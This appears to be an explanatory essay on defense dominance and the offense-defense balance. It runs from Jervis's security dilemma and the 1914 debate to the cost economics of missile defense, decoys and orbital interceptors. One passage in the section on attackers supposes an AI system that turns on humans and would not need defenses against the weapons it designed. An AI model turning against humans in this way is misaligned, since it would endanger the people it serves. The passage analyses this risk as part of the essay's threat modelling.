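# Defense dominance and the long-term future: whether protective technology can outpace offensive technology

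## What defense dominance means

Defense dominance is a situation in which protecting something takes fewer resources than attacking it. The term comes from the study of war between states, and writers on humanity's long-term future have since applied it to biotechnology, software and the settlement of other galaxies. If advanced technology makes attack possible with few resources while protection requires many, someone may eventually destroy or conquer everyone else. Separate groups could live side by side for a very long time without having to trust one another if protection takes far fewer resources than attack.

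A medieval castle and an engineered virus are near opposite ends of the range from defense dominance to offense dominance. Caernarfon Castle in north Wales held out with a garrison of around thirty when Welsh troops with French support besieged it in 1403 and 1404. According to NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, defense was dominant during much of the medieval period because castles were costly and difficult to capture. With a contagious pathogen, defenders have the harder task. One laboratory could make and release it, and it would then spread from host to host, while everyone else would have to detect it, develop a vaccine or drug, and manufacture and distribute enough doses. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that such countermeasures would lag behind new threats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*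 (2026) is more cautious and cites a single study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity.

A fair comparison of attack and defense has to include the cost of building fortifications as well as the cost of manning them. At Caernarfon, the garrison was only a small part of the castle's cost. The English crown spent between £20,000 and £25,000 on the castle and town walls from 1284 to 1330, an enormous sum for the time. When Welsh rebels arrived in 1294, the unfinished castle had only a ditch and a temporary barricade to protect it, and they took it quickly.

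### The cost ratio

The offense-defense balance expresses this comparison as the amount an attacker must spend to succeed divided by the amount the defender must spend to prevent it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote an example from the security scholar Sean Lynn-Jones. If one state invests $1 million in its military and adopts a defensive strategy, and another must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against it, the balance is 3:1, or 3.

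A ratio above 1 favors the defender and a ratio below 1 favors the attacker. "Dominant" is best kept for a wide margin. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group could build and release a harmful agent for $100,000, and that stopping it would take $10 million of monitoring, protective equipment and vaccines. The ratio is then 0.01. Each dollar of attack calls for a hundred dollars of protection, and the situation is clearly offense-dominant. (Some authors turn the fraction upside down. Garfinkel and Dafoe divide the defender's investment by the attacker's, so that in their formulas a larger number means an easier attack.)

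The ratio compares what each side would need to spend, which can differ a good deal from what it does spend. Higher spending by defenders of computer systems therefore doesn't show that the balance favors offense, although *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) mentions this as a common inference. Offense can be expensive too, estimates of its cost vary widely, and a defender may spend its money badly. The same paper lists other meanings people have given the balance, including the extent of the damage and the difficulty of the operation. Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article is the foundation of most later work, also counted the advantage of striking first. Scholars still dispute how to measure the balance.

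A ratio also needs a definition of success. An invader might want a border province or the whole country, and the two would take different amounts of investment. Many attacks succeed only in part or only with some probability, so Garfinkel and Dafoe use contest success functions, which are formulas for the attacker's expected result given how much each side invests.

### Attack on what, and by whom

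Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is sometimes more appropriate to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than "the" balance, because the balance depends heavily on which objective, form of conflict and set of actors one considers.

The ratio depends on the attacker's objective. If a country spends $10 billion on its army and border defenses, and its neighbor would need $30 billion to conquer it, the ratio for conquest is 3. If the same neighbor could wreck the country's cities with $1 billion of missiles, and interceptors good enough to stop them would cost $20 billion, the ratio for destruction is 0.05. A world can therefore be defense-dominant against conquest and offense-dominant against destruction at the same time. Coercion, in which the attacker threatens damage to extract a concession, mostly follows the ratio for destruction, though the attacker must also make the threat believable. In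 1998, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera used "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is fairly easy, so the missiles in the example would not count. Much of the disagreement about whether the modern world favors attack or defense comes from differences of this kind.

*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) argues that breaking into an information system is easy and fairly cheap, but that using a computer to damage machinery is difficult and expensive. Its main evidence is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. The attackers had to learn how Iran ran its centrifuges, down to the methods and settings for controlling pressure, and engineers do not generally keep such knowledge on computers. Collecting it was the main expense. Slayton estimates that the operation probably cost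 the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the nuclear program back by less than three months. Stuxnet is only one operation, and outsiders can only estimate its cost, but it undermines the blanket claim that offense wins in cyberspace.

The attacker's identity matters as much as its aim. A state that wants territory needs an army to take it and an administration to keep it. A group of twenty people cannot conquer a country, but it might be able to release a pathogen. States also have a reason to defend against their own inventions, because rivals tend to copy them. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to an essay that expected the balance to stay steady partly for this reason, accepts the point for states but doubts that it applies to AI systems. An AI system that turned on humans might not need to defend itself against humans using the weapons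 it had designed, in which case it would have no motive to develop defenses against those weapons.

Finally, whether defense has the advantage depends on the level at which it is measured. The defender usually has the advantage in a single battle. By an old rule of thumb, an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point where it tries to break through. But the attacker can still have the advantage over a whole campaign. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but did not extend it along the Belgian frontier, and the German plan of 1940 relied on this gap.

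Individual technologies are harder to classify than battles because many are dual-use, meaning they serve both protection and attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a program that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it, whether attacker or defender.

Someone attacking a whole civilization can choose the method of attack. If nine ways of destroying a civilization take enormous resources and a tenth takes few, the tenth determines the ratio. Defense dominance is therefore much harder to achieve for a civilization than for any one technology, and claims about it at the largest scale call for care. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, an essay on war between civilizations that each command the energy of a galaxy, concludes that an attacker would have to use far more mass and energy to destroy its opponent than the opponent would need to protect itself.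 The conclusion assumes that both sides are equally capable and equally paranoid, and that no one can travel faster than light. Even then, the essay allows that a surprise attack could cripple a careless defender.

### Deterrence, peace, safety and superiority

Deterrence prevents an attack by threatening punishment, and it can work even where defense is hopeless. In the 1980s the United States began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to intercept nuclear missiles in flight. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that, despite heavy investment, an impermeable defense proved unfeasible and offense remained dominant. The two superpowers avoided nuclear war without such a defense, and the usual explanation is that each feared the other's retaliation. Deterrence requires an attacker whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose, whereas a wall or a vaccine works just as well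 against an anonymous or suicidal attacker.

Defense dominance also doesn't guarantee peace. A high ratio makes an attack more expensive, but an attacker who values the prize enough will still attack. In Lynn-Jones's example, a $3 million offensive is still worthwhile if the conquered land is worth $50 million. Slayton makes the same point about Stuxnet. Both sides valued the Iranian program at far more than the operation cost either of them, so the attack went ahead despite its unfavorable cost.

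A shift toward offense can leave states better or worse off, depending on where the balance starts. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they must pay for large armies and any wars that break out are also large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less costly. That result is not very reassuring if the weapon could kill most of the people on Earth.

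Absolute risk can also be high despite a favorable ratio. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organizations that are slow to modernize their computer security, points out that an attacker who invests something will have the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. Risk also grows with the number of attackers. If protection limits each hostile group to a 1 percent chance of success in a year, and a hundred such groups act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent.

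The offense-defense balance compares the costs of attack and defense, so it can favor defense even when the attacker has superiority in resources. In Lynn-Jones's example, every dollar of defense offsets three dollars of offense, but a state with $4 million to spend still defeats one with $1 million. A technological lead does not guarantee safety either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which studies how AI capabilities spread from leading developers to everyone else, gives the example of a defender who has the better model for predicting protein structures but might still struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

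### When protection arrives late

All these ratios can change over time, and the long-run balance may differ from the short-run one. A vaccine may eventually make a virus harmless at low cost, but people lack that protection during the temporary gap of months or years before the vaccine exists.

Attackers can gain a temporary advantage even when both sides improve at the same pace. In an article for War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a case in which attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws. At first this helps attackers, because there are many flaws and the two sides mostly find different ones. In the long run, the defender finds every flaw that anyone could find, leaving none to exploit. Defense could therefore win in the end even if attacks first become more frequent and more damaging.

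How much a gap matters depends on whether the victim can recover from the harm done during it. A company whose data is stolen can restore its systems and patch the flaw, but a conquered state may not get another chance. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* acknowledges that even a small period of offense dominance can let one state subjugate another completely, although others will notice and copy the weapon. If the harm is human extinction, no one will be left to respond or to benefit from defense dominance in the long run.

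*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, observes that defensive advantages have so far been temporary. Castles and trench warfare each favored the defender until new means of attack overcame them. This history is a reason not to assume that a defensive advantage will last just because it exists today.

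### The two claims

MacAskill thinks the pattern could end at technological maturity, when nearly every useful technology that anyone can invent already exists. No new weapon or defense would then arrive to upset the balance, so it would tend to persist. For this reason, writers on the long-term future care more about the balance at maturity than about the balance today.

They hope to avoid an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Such a loss includes a world in which people survive under a tyranny that never ends. Here, a future is stable if the risk of catastrophe does not persist and conquest does not remain advantageous. Even a small risk makes survival over long periods unlikely if it never falls. At a constant yearly risk of one in a thousand, a civilization has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years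 and roughly one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. If conquest remained advantageous, wars would continue until one power had absorbed the rest.

One claim about defense dominance is that no future with advanced technology will be stable without it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* makes the closest argument in the literature. While a technology is still improving, responsible developers can stay ahead of malicious users and prepare for misuse. Once performance approaches a ceiling, that lead shrinks or vanishes, and the ability to defend against misuse depends on whether the capability itself favors offense or defense. At technological maturity, every field would be at such a ceiling. The argument assumes that the capability spreads, so it doesn't apply to a world that keeps dangerous technology out of most hands.

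The other claim is that defense dominance is sufficient for a stable future. Forethought comes closest to this in MacAskill's remark that a stable balance of power, with no one group in control, could exist if the situation stays defense-dominant up until maturity and at maturity. Requiring defense dominance up until maturity rules out a fatal gap along the way. But MacAskill doesn't guarantee this outcome, and he is discussing the seizure of territory and resources, so destruction has to be assessed separately. He also declines to say whether such a world would be good, since whoever held the most at the start might keep it indefinitely, a form of what he and others call lock-in.

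The other routes to stability are deterrence, a single dominant authority and restricted access to dangerous technology. If any of them could hold for as long as the technology exists, defense dominance would not be necessary for stability. It would not be sufficient if a civilization could still fall to an attacker with enough resources, or to a lucky one among very many, even when every attack takes far more resources than the defense against it.

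## War between states: the theory from 1932 to 2001

In February 1932, delegates from about sixty countries met in Geneva to negotiate disarmament. Many hoped to ban "offensive" weapons and keep "defensive" ones. President Roosevelt told the conference in a 1933 message that if every nation gave up the weapons that make a successful attack possible, defenses would become impregnable and every frontier would be secure. But the delegates could not agree on which weapons these were. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The Germans called France's border forts offensive because an army preparing to invade could shelter in them.

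Some distinctions did win support. A committee of military experts held that weapons that could not move under their own power were fit only for defending territory, and most nations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to a state planning an attack. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, argued that some weapons were clearly offensive and others clearly defensive, even if some were hard to classify. But the conference produced no treaty. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the talks lapsed the following year.

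### The security dilemma and four possible worlds

Jervis made the delegates' problem one half of a theory about when states can live in peace. States have no higher authority to protect them, so each has to look after its own safety. The security dilemma is that when one state arms to protect itself, it makes others less safe and leads them to arm too, whereas a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany each had good reason to fear the other's navy, whatever the other intended. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory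 could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

The advantage has two parts. One is the cost of defense relative to attack, which mainly affects arms races. The other is the benefit of striking first, given the forces both sides already have, which affects how dangerous a crisis is.

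Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 cents of arms offsets a dollar of the other side's. If one state spends an extra $100 million, its neighbor can restore its safety with $50 million. The first state responds with $25 million, and so on. Each response is smaller than the last, so the race ends after the two have spent about $200 million in total. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50 instead, the neighbor responds to the same $100 million with $150 million, the first state responds with $225 million, and the race stops only when one of them runs out of money.

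When offensive forces are easy to recognize, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming its neighbors. It also gets a warning, because an aggressor has to build and deploy the means of attack first. Jervis accepts that almost no weapon is useful only for attack. German tanks led the invasion of France in 1940, but well-placed French tanks could have cut the invaders off. He points out, though, that France needed tanks only because Germany had them, whereas Germany would have needed tanks to break through the French lines even if France had none.

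Putting the two questions together gives Jervis four possible worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but states may all be able to feel safe |
| **States can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, in which even a peaceful state buys the same weapons as an aggressor and has reason to use them early. Jervis thinks that in most periods of history defense had the advantage but was hard to distinguish from offense. In his account, fortifications made attack difficult, but the armies and mobile guns that supported them could also invade. Where offense has the advantage but can be distinguished from defense, a peaceful state can choose forces that threaten no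 one, though it may find them too expensive.

The doubly stable world stays peaceful because no one gains by making the first aggressive move. A peaceful state can protect itself for less money with defensive forces than with offensive ones, so a state that buys offensive forces reveals its plans while others still have time to respond. In a crisis, leaders can wait and negotiate because a surprise attack would achieve little. If the states are also roughly equal in size, a large enough defensive advantage makes aggression almost impossible. Jervis adds that such a world would probably keep whatever states value distributed as it already is.

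Governments can sometimes create part of this advantage by agreement. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was then too small to defeat the American fleet far from Japan, and an American fleet crossing the ocean would have had no protected bases. The arrangement worked for a time, largely because the Pacific is so wide.

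### From easy conquest to war

*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) describes ten ways easy conquest makes war more likely. Greedy states expect to gain territory with little effort. Frightened states also expand, to acquire defensible borders or raw materials, and they resist a rival's expansion more fiercely because a small conquest can supply the resources for a larger one.

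Easy conquest also increases the reward for striking first. A surprise attack might, for example, turn a state's two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. That shift changes little if an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to conquer, but it could decide the war if the attacker needs only one and a half times. Each side then has a reason to strike before the other. For the same reason, a state that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight now, while it has what Van Evera calls a window of opportunity.

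Diplomacy also suffers. Leaders become readier to present their rivals with a fait accompli, a sudden move that the leaders cannot reverse without humiliation. They negotiate less, because even a small violation of an agreement could be fatal, so they want near-certain proof of compliance. They also become more secretive, which makes such proof harder to get. Secrecy can lead rivals to underestimate each other, and it excludes advisers who might have noticed a bad plan.

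When offense has the advantage, arms races speed up because the opening weeks of a war may decide it, leaving no time to mobilize. The advantage also reinforces itself, since states buy more offensive forces and find it harder to restrain allies they cannot do without. Threatened states also come to each other's aid sooner, which counters these dangers, but Van Evera thinks the dangers outweigh this benefit.

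The political scientist James Fearon raised a more basic objection in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a paper he presented in 1995. He argued that if conquest is easy, losing a war may mean losing everything, which should make states more careful. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few leaders in history have reasoned this way.

### 1914 and the historical test

All ten effects can follow from a belief that conquest is easy, even if the belief is false. Van Evera therefore scored both the actual balance and the balance as leaders saw it for eight periods of European history, and compared them with the amount of war between great powers:

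| Period | Actual balance favored | Leaders thought it favored | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
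| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

The two balances differ in only one period, 1890–1918, so the argument that beliefs matter more than reality depends heavily on the First World War.

By 1914 defenders had fast-firing rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches. Railways let them reinforce a threatened point faster than an invader could, because the invader could not use the defenders' lines. Most leaders still expected attackers to win. Prussia had won its wars of 1866 and 1870 quickly, and they assumed the next war would also be short. In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre argued for a larger standing army because he thought the fighting would be decided before reservists arrived three to four weeks later. France adopted a highly offensive war plan that year, and Russia did so in 1914.

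Van Evera finds nine of his ten effects in the years before the war, all except the failure to negotiate. Austria and Germany attempted a fait accompli in July 1914, partly because a land arms race had convinced them their position would get worse. Russia and France mobilized early for fear of being late. Each government had kept its military plans secret, so each misjudged how the others would react. Jervis argues that if the armies had known how strong defense was, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

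Everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications would protect a fleet in its own waters. At the start of the war each navy prepared to defend itself, and neither felt the pressure to strike first that drove the armies. The comparison between navies and armies is useful because it involves the same governments in the same crisis, though it isn't a controlled experiment, since a fleet cannot occupy a capital.

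Historians and political scientists still disagree about how well the theory explains the First World War. In an essay included in a Harvard Belfer Center reader on offense-defense theory, Scott Sagan argued that the offensive plans were not simply a delusion, because France needed Russia to attack Germany from the east, and a Russian army able only to defend its own border could not have helped. Van Evera accepts that protecting an ally may require offensive forces. Jervis also admits that his theory cannot easily explain why the same powers avoided war in several earlier crises. Belief in the offensive probably made the July crisis harder to stop, but it doesn't explain the war on its own.

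The First World War also showed that a defensive advantage protects whoever holds the ground. Germany overran most of Belgium and part of northern France in the opening weeks, and trenches and machine guns then made it very hard for Britain and France to push the Germans out. Strong defenses may therefore favor the state that attacks first, if it can seize territory quickly and fortify it.

Before the Second World War, the main mistake was instead that Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated the offense, so German expansion frightened them less than it should have. Van Evera thinks this weakened the coalition against Hitler. A mistaken belief in defense dominance can therefore be dangerous too, because a state that knows better can exploit it.

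Van Evera's other tests are weaker, as he acknowledges. Over two centuries, the United States, protected by two oceans, fought other great powers three times, while Britain, France, Russia and Germany averaged five. Its democratic government or its lack of powerful neighbors might explain the difference equally well. In China between 722 and 221 BCE, wars became more frequent and brutal as larger infantry armies and siege engines strengthened the offense. His evidence that the offense grew stronger includes the fall in the number of states from two hundred to seven and finally to one. But wars eliminated many of those states, so he is measuring offensive strength partly by the wars it supposedly caused.

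### Can anyone measure the balance?

Jack Levy had identified the underlying problem in 1984, in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology*. Writers had used the balance to mean the ease of taking territory, the character of particular weapons, the resources that each side needs or the benefit of striking first. The balance can favor defense under one of these meanings and offense under another. For example, rifles may make frontal attacks suicidal but don't protect bombers on an open runway, so two states may find conquest hard and a surprise attack tempting. A hypothesis that is plausible under one meaning may not be under another. Levy also found that historians disagreed about whether offense or defense had the advantage in many periods, and concluded that the concept was too vague to be of much use.

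Van Evera defined the balance broadly to include technology, military doctrine, geography, popular support for governments and alliances, since they all affect how hard a country is to conquer. This breadth helps his theory fit more of history but makes the scores harder to check. He calls them "author's estimates" and weights the factors roughly as standard histories do. He also knew which periods had been violent when he assigned the scores, as anyone scoring European history would.

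In the same 1998 issue of *International Security*, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed a stricter measure. They apply the cost ratio only to taking territory, assume that both sides choose the best strategy and mix of forces, and separate the balance from a state's wealth and military skill. These restrictions prevent a rich country's victory or a badly led army's defeat from counting as evidence about the balance. Glaser and Kaufmann argue that the calculation is feasible because military planners already make similar estimates of how a campaign would go.

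Their proposal answers much of Levy's complaint about definitions, but it makes the balance harder to infer from history, because the balance describes what well-run armies would achieve rather than what actual armies did. Before concluding from the fall of France in 1940 that offense had the advantage, a researcher would have to work out how France would have done with a better deployment, and experts can disagree about that indefinitely.

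In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), Keir Lieber tested many writers' assumption that technologies that improve mobility help attackers and those that improve firepower help defenders. He examined major innovations, including railways and tanks, and found that neither the outcomes of wars nor leaders' decisions to start them reliably followed this rule. Van Evera's own account includes an exception, since railways made armies more mobile but helped defenders in the First World War. Supporters of the theory can reply that technology is only one factor in the balance, as Jervis and Van Evera both say, and that Joffre and his contemporaries did plan around the offensive. This defends the broad theory, but it means that the balance cannot be judged from weapons alone.

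Stephen Biddle went further in *Rebuilding the Foundations of Offense-Defense Theory* (2001), arguing that how armies use their forces matters more than their technology. A deep defense with reserves ready to counterattack can stop an attacker who would break through a thin, passive line. In March 1918 the Germans, with few tanks and much the same weapons as before, advanced about forty miles on a front where trenches and machine guns had long produced stalemate. Glaser and Kaufmann could answer that their measure already assumes the best use of forces. Van Evera could point out that he includes doctrine in the balance and credits German doctrine with making the tank an offensive weapon. Biddle wanted to repair the theory, not abandon it. But if he is right, the balance can change when one army retrains, even without new technology.

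The theory's account of fear is more useful for thinking about the long-term future than its measurements of the balance between offense and defense. Rivals who think a first strike could decide a war are dangerous to each other, and this would be as true of new weapons as of rifles and railways. But scholars still disagree about when offense or defense had the advantage in two centuries of well-documented European wars, and forecasters have far less evidence about weapons that do not exist yet.

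The theory also concerns attackers with territory to lose. Modern great powers are hard to destroy. Van Evera counts only two cases since 1789 in which unprovoked aggressors overran one, and France, the victim in both, recovered its sovereignty each time. A small armed group may have no territory, may not be acting out of fear, and may not care whether its target has peaceful intentions. Jervis touches on such attackers in discussing guerrillas, who usually depend on local support and so fight best at home. He writes that offense would have the advantage if guerrillas could operate just as easily abroad and if destroying each one took ten defenders.

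## Missile defense: the attempt to build a defense-dominant nuclear world since 1983

Nuclear weapons made it practically impossible to protect cities in a major war. In the Second World War, defenders who shot down one bomber in ten on every raid could wear out an air force within weeks, whereas stopping even nine in ten nuclear missiles would not save a country's cities. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, one warhead exploding over a large American city could kill a million people. By the cost ratio, offense heavily dominates defense in the nuclear world when the aim is destruction, although no state has conquered a nuclear-armed rival.

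### Retaliation as a substitute for defense

Jervis explained why in the same 1978 article that set out his four worlds. A nuclear attacker can destroy its victim's cities, but if enough of the victim's missiles survive, the attacker loses its own cities in return. Conquest is then pointless, even though no one could have stopped the first missiles. Jervis concluded that secure retaliation has the same effect as a defensive advantage. Two rivals can both have a secure retaliatory force, and neither needs to match everything the other buys. If 100 warheads are enough to ruin the attacker, it matters little whether the attacker owns 2,000 or 3,000, as long as 100 of the victim's survive. Jervis also put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at less than 1 percent of national income.

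Deterrence still depends on physical protection, but the protection is for weapons instead of people. Hiding a missile submarine costs much less than finding one, and a rival would need to destroy nearly all of them at once to prevent retaliation. The nuclear peace therefore relies on defense dominance in one narrow area, the survival of the retaliatory force.

This is the main counterexample to the claim that a future with advanced weapons must be defense-dominant to be stable. Its strength depends on how long deterrence can last. There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in 1949. But even with a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would be about 46 percent, so the record can't rule out a risk that large. At that rate, deterrence would almost certainly fail within a thousand years.

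Deterrence doesn't prevent accidents. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Leaders can also miscalculate. They may attack an opponent they wrongly expect to give in, or fire early because they wrongly expect an attack. Deterrence also can't restrain attackers who have nothing to lose or whom no one can identify.

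### Reagan's initiative and Nitze's criteria

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He wanted to protect Americans by destroying Soviet missiles in flight rather than by threatening retaliation. The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), went against the thinking behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The two superpowers had agreed in the treaty to deploy only limited defenses against each other's long-range missiles, which left both open to retaliation.

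By February 1985, a defense-dominant world was an official aim of American policy. In a speech in Philadelphia that month, Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, turned the president's hope into a plan. The *Editorial Note* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian quotes the speech's central passage. For ten years, the United States would seek radical cuts in offensive nuclear arms. During a transition period after that, non-nuclear defenses would contribute more and more to preventing war. The transition could end with the elimination of all nuclear arms.

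Nitze also said that the defenses had to be able to survive an attack on themselves, because otherwise, as Time reported him saying, they would be "tempting targets". They also had to be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defense had to be cheaper than adding enough offense to overcome it. These two requirements, along with the obvious one that the system work, became known as the *Nitze criteria*. Congress soon made survivability and cost-effectiveness at the margin legal conditions for deploying an SDI system.

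The cost criterion applies Jervis's reasoning about arms races to each side's additional spending. If an extra warhead costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it, a shield speeds up the race. If the interceptors cost less, both sides have a reason to move from offense to defense.

### The cost of one more warhead

A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. Its warheads then coast through space for another 20 to 30 minutes, and since there is no air to slow light objects down, a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Suppose each warhead travels with *d* decoys that the defender can't tell apart from it, and the defender fires *k* interceptors at every object. One more warhead then adds 1 + *d* objects and calls for *k*(1 + *d*) more interceptors. Defense wins the cost race only if

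*k*(1 + *d*) × cost of one interceptor < cost of one more warhead with its *d* decoys

where the cost of the warhead includes its share of the missile.

With two interceptors per object and nine decoys per warhead, the defender needs 20 more interceptors for each warhead the attacker adds. If the warhead and its decoys cost, hypothetically, $20 million, defense is cheaper than offense only if each interceptor costs less than $1 million. The SM-3 Block IIA, an existing interceptor that works in space, costs $27 million to $30 million, according to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026). Twenty of them would cost 27 to 30 times as much as the warhead and its decoys. As the number of decoys grows, the price of the warhead matters less, and eventually defense is cheaper only if the interceptors fired at each decoy balloon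 cost less than the balloon.

Much of the technical argument about missile defense is therefore about whether the defender can tell warheads from decoys, which would bring *d* back to zero. The American Physical Society panel considers this problem unsolved. An attacker can make decoys that look like warheads, or hide the warhead in a balloon so that it looks like a decoy. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors. Ten North Korean missiles, each carrying one warhead and nine convincing decoys, would present 100 possible targets.

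Missile silos are easier to defend than cities because a country can give up most of its silos but not most of its cities. Suppose a country has 1,000 silos and needs only 100 of them to survive an attack. It can secretly choose 100 and concentrate its interceptors on them, while the attacker has to treat all 1,000 as defended.

Defending cities also requires stopping nearly every warhead. Suppose an attacker launches 1,000 warheads and the defender takes two shots at each, with a 90 percent chance of success per shot. Each warhead has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance of getting through, so about 10 arrive. With four shots at each, the chance that at least one arrives falls to about 10 percent, but this takes 4,000 interceptors, or 40,000 if the attacker adds nine decoys per warhead.

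The calculation assumes that the shots fail independently. A disguise that gets a warhead past the first interceptor will probably get it past the second as well. If it always does, the second shot adds nothing and 100 of the 1,000 warheads arrive. A 90 percent success rate is also optimistic. The panel cites an estimate that Israeli and American defenses stopped 60 to 80 percent of the medium-range missiles in an Iranian attack in 2024. Those missiles flew at less than half the speed of an intercontinental one. If each shot had a 70 percent chance of success, two independent shots would let about 90 of the 1,000 warheads through.

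### Interceptors in orbit

Defenders can avoid the decoy problem by hitting the missile while its engines are still burning. Brilliant Pebbles, the best-known plan to come out of SDI, would have done this with thousands of small interceptors in orbit. But the interceptors circle the Earth, so at any moment most are too far from the launch site to help. If *A* interceptors must be in orbit to keep one within reach, an extra missile launched with the others requires *k* × *A* more interceptors, which raises the defender's costs much as decoys do.

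*A* depends heavily on the time available to intercept a missile. An interceptor can cover a circle whose radius is roughly its speed multiplied by that time, so halving the time quadruples the number of interceptors needed. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that Brilliant Pebbles would pass the marginal cost test. They assumed that interceptors would have about 600 seconds to stop a Soviet SS-18 missile before it released all its warheads. Lair and colleagues calculate that the real figure was under 360 seconds. The physicist Richard Garwin replied to Canavan and Teller that the Soviets could build missiles whose engines burned for only 100 seconds by adding about 5 percent to their weight.

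Brilliant Pebbles interceptors were also vulnerable to attack. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where Teller worked, estimated that small ground-launched anti-satellite weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Pebbles. The anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have since tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study, so the real ratio is likely lower. The United States canceled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993.

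### Why a partial shield can reward striking first

A shield works best against a weak attack, and retaliation after a successful first strike is weak. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 800 of the other's before launch. One of them then builds a shield. The table shows how many warheads would land on the shielded state:

| Warheads the shield can stop | If the shielded state strikes first | If its rival strikes first |
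|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 900 |
| 200 | 0 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

A shield that can stop 200 warheads would do little against a large first strike, but it could stop the retaliation of a rival that had already lost most of its missiles. In a crisis, a rival that fears this may attack before it loses its missiles, or prepare to launch them at the first warning, which makes a false alarm like the one in 1983 more dangerous. Reagan acknowledged part of the problem in his 1983 speech, when he said that others could see defenses paired with offensive weapons as "fostering an aggressive policy".

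Glenn Kent and David Thaler of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a measure of this danger in *First-Strike Stability* (1989). For each side, they divided the expected loss from striking first by the expected loss from letting the other side do so, and multiplied the two ratios. The result is near 1 when neither side gains much by going first and near 0 when the pressure to do so is strong. In the table, the shielded state's ratio falls from 0.2 without a shield to 0.11 and then to 0. Kent and Thaler extended the method to missile defense in 1990 and found that defenses able to blunt retaliation can weaken stability. Defenses that protect only missile silos strengthen it, because more of the retaliatory force survives.

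The danger would pass if both sides completed their shields, as in the bottom row of the table, but Charles Glaser argued in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984) that even this world might be worse than one of mutual vulnerability. A small improvement in one side's forces changes almost nothing when each side has thousands of warheads, but if both had near-perfect shields, the first to find a way through could destroy the other without fear of retaliation. Both would fear such a breakthrough and race to achieve it first. Conventional war might also become more likely, since leaders would no longer fear that it could end in nuclear destruction. Glaser accepted that defenses would reduce the damage if war came, but this benefit would have to outweigh the higher chance of war. His point about breakthroughs would carry less weight at technological maturity, but it applies at every earlier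 stage.

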